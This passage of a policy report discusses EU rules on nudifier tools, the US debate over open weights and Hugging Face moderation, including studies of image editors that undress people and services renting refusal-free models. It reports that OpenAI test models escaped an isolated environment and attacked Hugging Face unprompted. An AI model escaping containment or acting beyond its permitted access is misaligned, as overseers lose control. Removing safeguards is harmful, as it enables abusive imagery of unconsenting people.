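Reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. Since then, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, and noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists further deadlines of 72 hours and 14 days. According to Sorena, a company that sells compliance services, stewards' reporting duty became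 relevant on the same September date, while their other duties start in December 2027. A steward has to report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that it takes part in developing the software, and severe incidents only if they affect the systems it provides for development, such as a download site.

Individual volunteers are mostly outside the Act. Only an organisation can be a steward, and people who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for have no duties under the Act. Sorena's *Open source software* explains that accepting donations without seeking a profit isn't commercial activity, but that a free program can still be commercial if its owner makes money from related services. A company that gives a program away and sells hosting for it may therefore find it hard to claim a volunteer project's exemption.

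Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026, including a part on open-source software. The guidance isn't binding and came out only about six weeks before the reporting duties began. Nobody yet knows how regulators would treat a dispute like the one over Ray, in which attackers used a missing login that the developers refused to call a vulnerability. But a company that has to decide within 24 hours whether to report an attack has less time to argue about what counts as a vulnerability.

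### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

From 2 December 2026, the EU prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. The ban also covers video, audio and the manipulation of existing material. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the ban wasn't in the Commission's original proposal. The Council, which represents member governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, aimed at "nudifier" apps.

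This ban comes much closer to regulating safeguards themselves than the one-third mark does. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not put a system on the market if it is intended to produce such material. A general image generator is also banned if it lacks adequate protection and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design. The Regulation's introduction lists measures that could count as protection, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests and filtering outputs.

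For open tools, the most important condition is that the outcome must be possible "without requiring significant technical modification". A provider has to plan for people who easily get round a safeguard, but not for those who substantially rebuild the system. Suppose a company publishes an image generator that can make realistic abusive pictures, and its only protection is a checker that users can disable with one setting, as they could in Diffusers. Changing a setting doesn't seem like a significant technical modification, so the company would be at risk. It would have a much better defence if it had also kept explicit images out of the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

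It is less clear whether fine-tuning counts as significant. It may take only hours and little money, but it alters the model itself. Official advice doesn't settle this yet. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't cover the new bans.

The ban covers open-source tools, because the AI Act's exemption for many open-source AI systems doesn't apply to prohibited practices. Under the new Regulation, if people get round a safeguard, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including when the release was open-source. A company that offers its system through a website could block the method for everyone, while a developer whose code is already on thousands of computers might be expected to fix the next version and warn users.

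The ban applies to AI systems, and the Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it. A complete image program with an interface is plainly a system, but a file of weights alone may not be, so someone who publishes only an altered model could argue that the ban doesn't apply. Regulators would have a good counterargument if the publisher advertised the file for making such images and the file ran in any common program, but no court has ruled on the point.

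People who modify a system can break the ban in two ways. If they supply a version intended for making the banned material, they are providers of a prohibited system, however little computing they used. If they use a system for that purpose, they are deployers, and the Regulation expressly includes deployers who circumvent someone else's safeguards. An artist's studio that turns off a filter to paint imaginary nudes doesn't break the ban, because the Regulation doesn't prohibit lawful uses, even when the system has weaker protection than it should. Testers who check whether a system can produce child abuse material may also have a defence, if national law allows it.

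The ban is weaker against individuals because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and because placing a system on the market means supplying it commercially. The police are more likely to handle cases where someone makes abusive images at home or shares a tool with friends, and the Regulation doesn't prevent prosecution under criminal law.

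Euronews (2026) puts the maximum fine for companies at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and national authorities can remove a system from the EU market. Those powers should work well against a nudifier app that takes payments, but less well against an anonymous uploader with no company to fine, whose file others can keep copying after the original is removed.

### The argument over open weights in the United States

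The US had no general ban on publishing model weights at the end of July 2026, when whether to restrict them became an urgent question. Earlier federal policy had mostly favoured openness. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecoms policy, found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models.

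*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how OpenAI models under internal testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without instructions from OpenAI's staff. On 24 July, soon after the news broke, companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it later. Three days after the letter, Nvidia led dozens of companies in forming the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for cyber defence.

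Nobody had announced a ban. The closest thing was an Axios report, which Perrigo cites, that the administration was considering banning leading Chinese models. That ban would be narrower and have different aims, but it would still remove much of what American developers build on, because many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

The attack is odd evidence for either side because the models that carried it out were closed. People who favour restriction argue that it shows what open models will soon be able to do. Perrigo reports a common view that open models are three to six months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI could shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, but the developer of an equally capable open model couldn't do the same.

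Supporters of open weights draw the opposite lesson from Hugging Face's defence. The company said it could detect the intrusion only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused to assist. Nvidia argues that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. That is a good argument for giving defenders a capable model that doesn't refuse them, but a closed developer could also offer one to defenders whose identity it has verified. With open weights, though, a small company under attack doesn't need to have applied for access in advance. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips that open models run on, and it agreed to buy Hugging Face a few weeks later.

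Anthropic, which sells closed models, didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never called for a ban on open weights and wouldn't support one. He proposed instead that the government test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed, and that any judgement about open models should "emerge from testing". He fears that attackers will have a built-in advantage over defenders in cybersecurity and biology.

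One reason to test open-weight models before release is that the developer can't withhold them afterwards. But a test of the model as published would measure refusals that someone could remove the same day. To be useful, the test would have to include the kind of retraining that OpenAI did on gpt-oss. Such retraining is expensive, so a rule requiring it could favour the largest companies.

Gomes doubts that one country's restrictions could contain models that people can copy across borders. He would build part of the control into the chips, which could keep verifiable records of training runs and limit unregistered computing. This might help with very large runs. But to catch someone removing refusals, the limit would have to be set below the 29 chip-hours in the earlier example, an amount that many students, researchers and small businesses use for ordinary work. Older chips without the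 feature would also stay in use for years.

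## What hosting platforms can remove

A hosting platform can remove an altered model once it finds the file, while suing or fining the person who altered it requires identifying them first. Hugging Face can remove a model the same day, even if its uploader is anonymous, lives abroad and has broken no law. Nvidia will acquire the power to remove models from the platform if its purchase of Hugging Face goes through.

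### How a platform controls what people download

Hugging Face's content policy, in a version dated April 2025, requires users to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that an upload could help someone generate child abuse or pro-terror material. The clause leaves uploaders to judge the risk themselves. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, captured this version in August 2026 and labels the clause as a rule for Australian users.

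Developers can also gate a model by requiring people to share their details or accept conditions before downloading it. This deters casual users and lets the developer see who downloaded the model, but anyone who gets access can pass the file on.

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face. The company promised in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* to consider where a reported model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. The company's policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, allows staff to ask the uploader for changes, take the model out of the site's rankings or label it "Not for All Audiences". They can also remove the model or close the uploader's account.

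Staff tried a milder measure in 2022 on GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive internet forum. They disabled its online demo and one-click deployment, which mainly kept out people with little technical skill. They later blocked all access to the model.

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, reporting a repository, the page that holds a model's files, opens a public discussion. Other users can then add evidence, but someone who finds a model that makes nude pictures of her may not want to report it publicly. The company also accepts reports by email.

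Copyright complaints follow a more formal procedure, in which the owner sends a takedown notice and the uploader can reply with a counter-notice. If the counter-notice meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face informs the owner, who has 14 US business days to take legal action. An uploader who disagrees with a moderation decision can complain to Hugging Face or, according to ConductAtlas, go to a certified dispute-settlement body. EU law provides for such bodies, but their decisions can't bind the platform.

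None of these measures affects copies that people have already downloaded. If Hugging Face removed gpt-oss-20b, the online shop's server would keep running its copy. But a company whose machines download the model from the site every time they start would have to find another copy.

A developer can't recall a model through the platform. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who makes a repository public gives other users a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use and copy its contents through the site. If the developer later closes the account, Hugging Face doesn't delete other users' copies.

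Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces, which are small web applications that let visitors use a model in a browser. It runs them on its own computers, so it can stop a Space for all its users. Some of those users could download the underlying model and run it themselves, but they would need suitable hardware and some technical skill.

### Altered models and models built for harm

Hugging Face doesn't take a model down just because someone has removed its refusals, and it hosts thousands of these models. GitHub's rule on AI tools doesn't mention refusals. Both platforms are stricter about projects built or promoted for particular harmful purposes.

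GitHub bans projects that are designed for, or in any way encourage, using AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. Its moderators look at a project's context, including its settings, marketing, documentation and links, and the help its maintainers give users. They could therefore allow a general photo editor but remove a copy with the same code if its owner advertises it for undressing people. This protects software with many legitimate uses, but an owner who hides a harmful purpose is harder to catch.

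Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Hugging Face's terms count software as content, so the rule can apply to models. But the wording about consent fits a picture better than a model, because many models can make both sexual and ordinary pictures of the same person. When Hugging Face updated the policy, it called consent a core value and promised to resolve conflicts between users collaboratively, "intervening only when necessary" (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023).

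| Project | Hugging Face | GitHub's rule on AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| General model altered to stop refusing | Thousands available | Not mentioned |
| Model that imitates a real person, with no stated sexual purpose | No explicit ban | Depends on the context |
| Tool promoted for making sexual images of people without consent | Banned | Banned |
| Model meant to write malicious code | Banned | Not mentioned |

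### The models that moved from Civitai

Civitai is a site where people share models for making images. Some users offered models of real people, mostly female celebrities. Many were LoRAs, small files that adjust a larger image model so that it produces images of a particular person. The news site 404 Media reported that people used them to make pornography of women who hadn't consented.

Payment processors pressured Civitai because they didn't want to be associated with this material. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai indicated in May 2025 that it would have to change its policy. Users began organising an archive on Discord. Later that month, Civitai banned models of real people and gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed them. The archivists then worked faster, and some shared software that copied models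 to Hugging Face in batches.

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models. 404 Media used their list to look for copies and found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the total. But the archivists were still uploading models when the article came out and may also have used other sites.

A search of Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't have found these copies, because the uploaders gave them names such as "Test model". *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the metadata of thousands of models on the two sites, meaning the descriptive information attached to each one. A platform could search metadata in the same way, but it would find only the models whose uploaders had labelled them honestly.

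404 Media found the copies through a separate website that the archivists had built to match the deleted models to their new locations. One way to look up a model there was by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so Hugging Face could have used the researchers' list to find exact copies, but not files that had been changed even slightly.

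Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. The models were still available more than a week later, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Transformer also found a model explicitly aimed at sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. It had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban.

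The company's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said staff were "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and encouraged people to report it. She didn't say whether Hugging Face searched for such models itself. Transformer then sent the company the addresses of the models it had found. By 24 July the company had removed some but not all of them, and it hadn't banned the most prolific uploaders. Transformer soon found many more such models from the same accounts.

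The ban probably still made these models harder to get, because people had to know about the archive and look up a model there instead of browsing Civitai. But it did little to stop someone determined to find a particular woman's model. Hugging Face removed only some of the models, and the people who had copied the models could still upload more.

### The 2026 test of image-editing tools

In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an investigation of Hugging Face's Spaces. Its three tests looked at safeguards in the code, what the models could do, and what people asked for.

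On 25 June, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories, then used a language model to look for safeguards in the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. The few with a check typically used Stable Diffusion's safety checker, a filter that Hugging Face's Diffusers library had made optional years before. The review covered only checks that a Space's author had written into the code, so it wouldn't have counted refusals by the model itself.

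To test what the models could do, the researchers identified the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces, using the site's default ranking. They gave nine models an AI-generated picture of a person and one undisguised request to undress that person, and seven complied. Nine models and one request are too few to estimate how many of the site's image editors would comply, but they show that a visitor could easily find one that would.

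To find out what people wanted from these tools, the researchers put their own image-editing Spaces on the site. They didn't advertise them for sexual use, and every request produced an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

About 73 per cent of the requests, or roughly 790, were sexual. Of these, 83 per cent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person pictured, and 95 per cent of those people were women. The researchers classed 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, about 53, as targeting a minor. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6 per cent of all requests, so most of the people pictured seem to have been private individuals, although some pictures may have been AI-generated.

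Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because the Spaces they studied weren't marketed as sexual, but it may not be one. Someone who got an error message might have reworded the request and tried again, and the second attempt would count as a new request. People who want to remove a background can use any mainstream image editor, while people with sexual requests are often refused elsewhere and may end up on Hugging Face. The figure therefore shows heavy demand for abusive images on these Spaces but doesn't establish what share of users asked for them.

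AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication. The main source for the company's response is a Wired report, cited in a letter that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some image-editor developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning output across the whole platform wouldn't be technically possible.

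No single filter would fit every Space, because thousands of people write them in different ways. But Hugging Face could require image-editing Spaces to include a filter, or test them before listing them. A 5 August update to the page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make these images. A platform would have to repeat such a test whenever a Space's code changed, but that is much easier than inspecting every request.

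Testing a model for child abuse material is harder, because a successful test would produce an illegal image. The preprint *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) investigates how to tell, without generating such images, whether someone fine-tuned a model on them. It notes that the words that trigger such images may also be disguised.

The committee's ranking member, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, wrote the letter on 30 July. She asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August how many Spaces it had removed and which technical limits had prevented filtering. In France, the High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

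*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) relays the argument that the EU's coming ban on "nudifier" apps is misdirected because the tools don't have to be apps. This objection is stronger for weight files than for Spaces, which look like the complete systems the ban covers, though a Space's author may be responsible for it instead of Hugging Face.

### Who gets a model removed

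Hugging Face's decisions have sometimes seemed inconsistent. In 2023 it removed several models that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder who removed one of them said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software the model was based on, and that Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonation without consent.

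Both reasons seem to apply to the similar models of President Joe Biden that 404 Media found still on the site. China had recently blocked Hugging Face, a move the company called "regrettable", so the removals looked like a possible attempt to please the Chinese government. 404 Media raised the question of selective enforcement but didn't show that China had asked for anything. Staff may have acted on the models that came to their attention without looking for others like them.

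Outside attention also seems to explain some later removals. AI safety experts asked companies why they supported image models that people used to make child abuse material, and reported in IEEE Spectrum that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was no longer on Hugging Face, "seemingly in response to our questions". Transformer got some of the celebrity models taken down by sending a list.

Relying on reports saves a platform from inspecting millions of models and limits how much staff interfere with users' work. But it favours people who can attract a journalist's interest. Most people pictured in the requests AI Forensics collected were probably not famous, and many may never learn that anyone has altered their photographs.

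### Companies that rent out altered models

People who want a model without refusals can also pay someone to run one for them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a service launched in September 2026 that offers altered versions of open-weight models, including the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Customers can use the models in a browser or connect their own software to them.

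The company wants to help people who attack computer systems to test their security. Its co-founder, identified only as Devon, said the goal was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating bad actors. Some cybersecurity firms find such altered models valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared the altered models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm.

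Abliteration.ai offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits. This could help a business control what its employees or users do with the model, but it doesn't restrain a customer who intends harm, because that customer chooses the limits. The company also said it was working on preventing violence. It had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so its stated aim of serving defenders depended largely on what customers told it.

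The owner of a paid service can cut off a customer who misuses it, just as the developer of a closed model can. Payment processors could also pressure the owner, as they did Civitai. But the service gives people without a powerful computer immediate access to a large altered model.

### Whether platforms are the best place to intervene

The main argument for acting through platforms is that a regulator could realistically deal with them, but not with everyone who modifies models anonymously. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) estimates tens of model developers and tens of distribution platforms, compared with thousands of people who modify models and millions who use them. It also finds that a few models produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos online, and that their variants spread largely through a few platforms, including Civitai.

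Displacement weakens the case for removal, but the Civitai migration doesn't show that removal is useless, because the archivists were organised and technically skilled. Many people who use a Space to make fake nudes of a classmate or colleague are probably neither, and some would give up if the tool disappeared. The benefit is likely to be greatest where a platform runs the model itself, because removing a Space takes away computing power as well as a file.

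Removal is much less precise for language models, because the same altered model has both harmless and harmful uses. If Hugging Face removed every altered model, it would hinder researchers and security testers as well as criminals, and people who already had copies could upload them elsewhere.

Even the existing rules could cause trouble for researchers. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, Hugging Face bans content that attempts to "generate malicious code". Read literally, the ban could apply to a model that a university published to help antivirus companies test their products. Automated checks can also make mistakes, and Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that their own classifier may have done so.

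A researcher who loses a model in this way has little power to get it back. Hugging Face's terms let the company remove content "at our sole discretion" if it has a concern, and close an account with or without cause. The terms also generally limit the company's liability for a free service to $50. The researcher could move to another site, but colleagues who followed a link in a published paper would find the model missing and might be unable to check the results.

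Gating would be a reasonable compromise for some altered models. Hugging Face could require uploaders to restrict downloads to people with a plausible research or security purpose, which would keep out casual users without cutting off defenders. But someone would have to check thousands of applications, and a single dishonest applicant could republish the model under another name.
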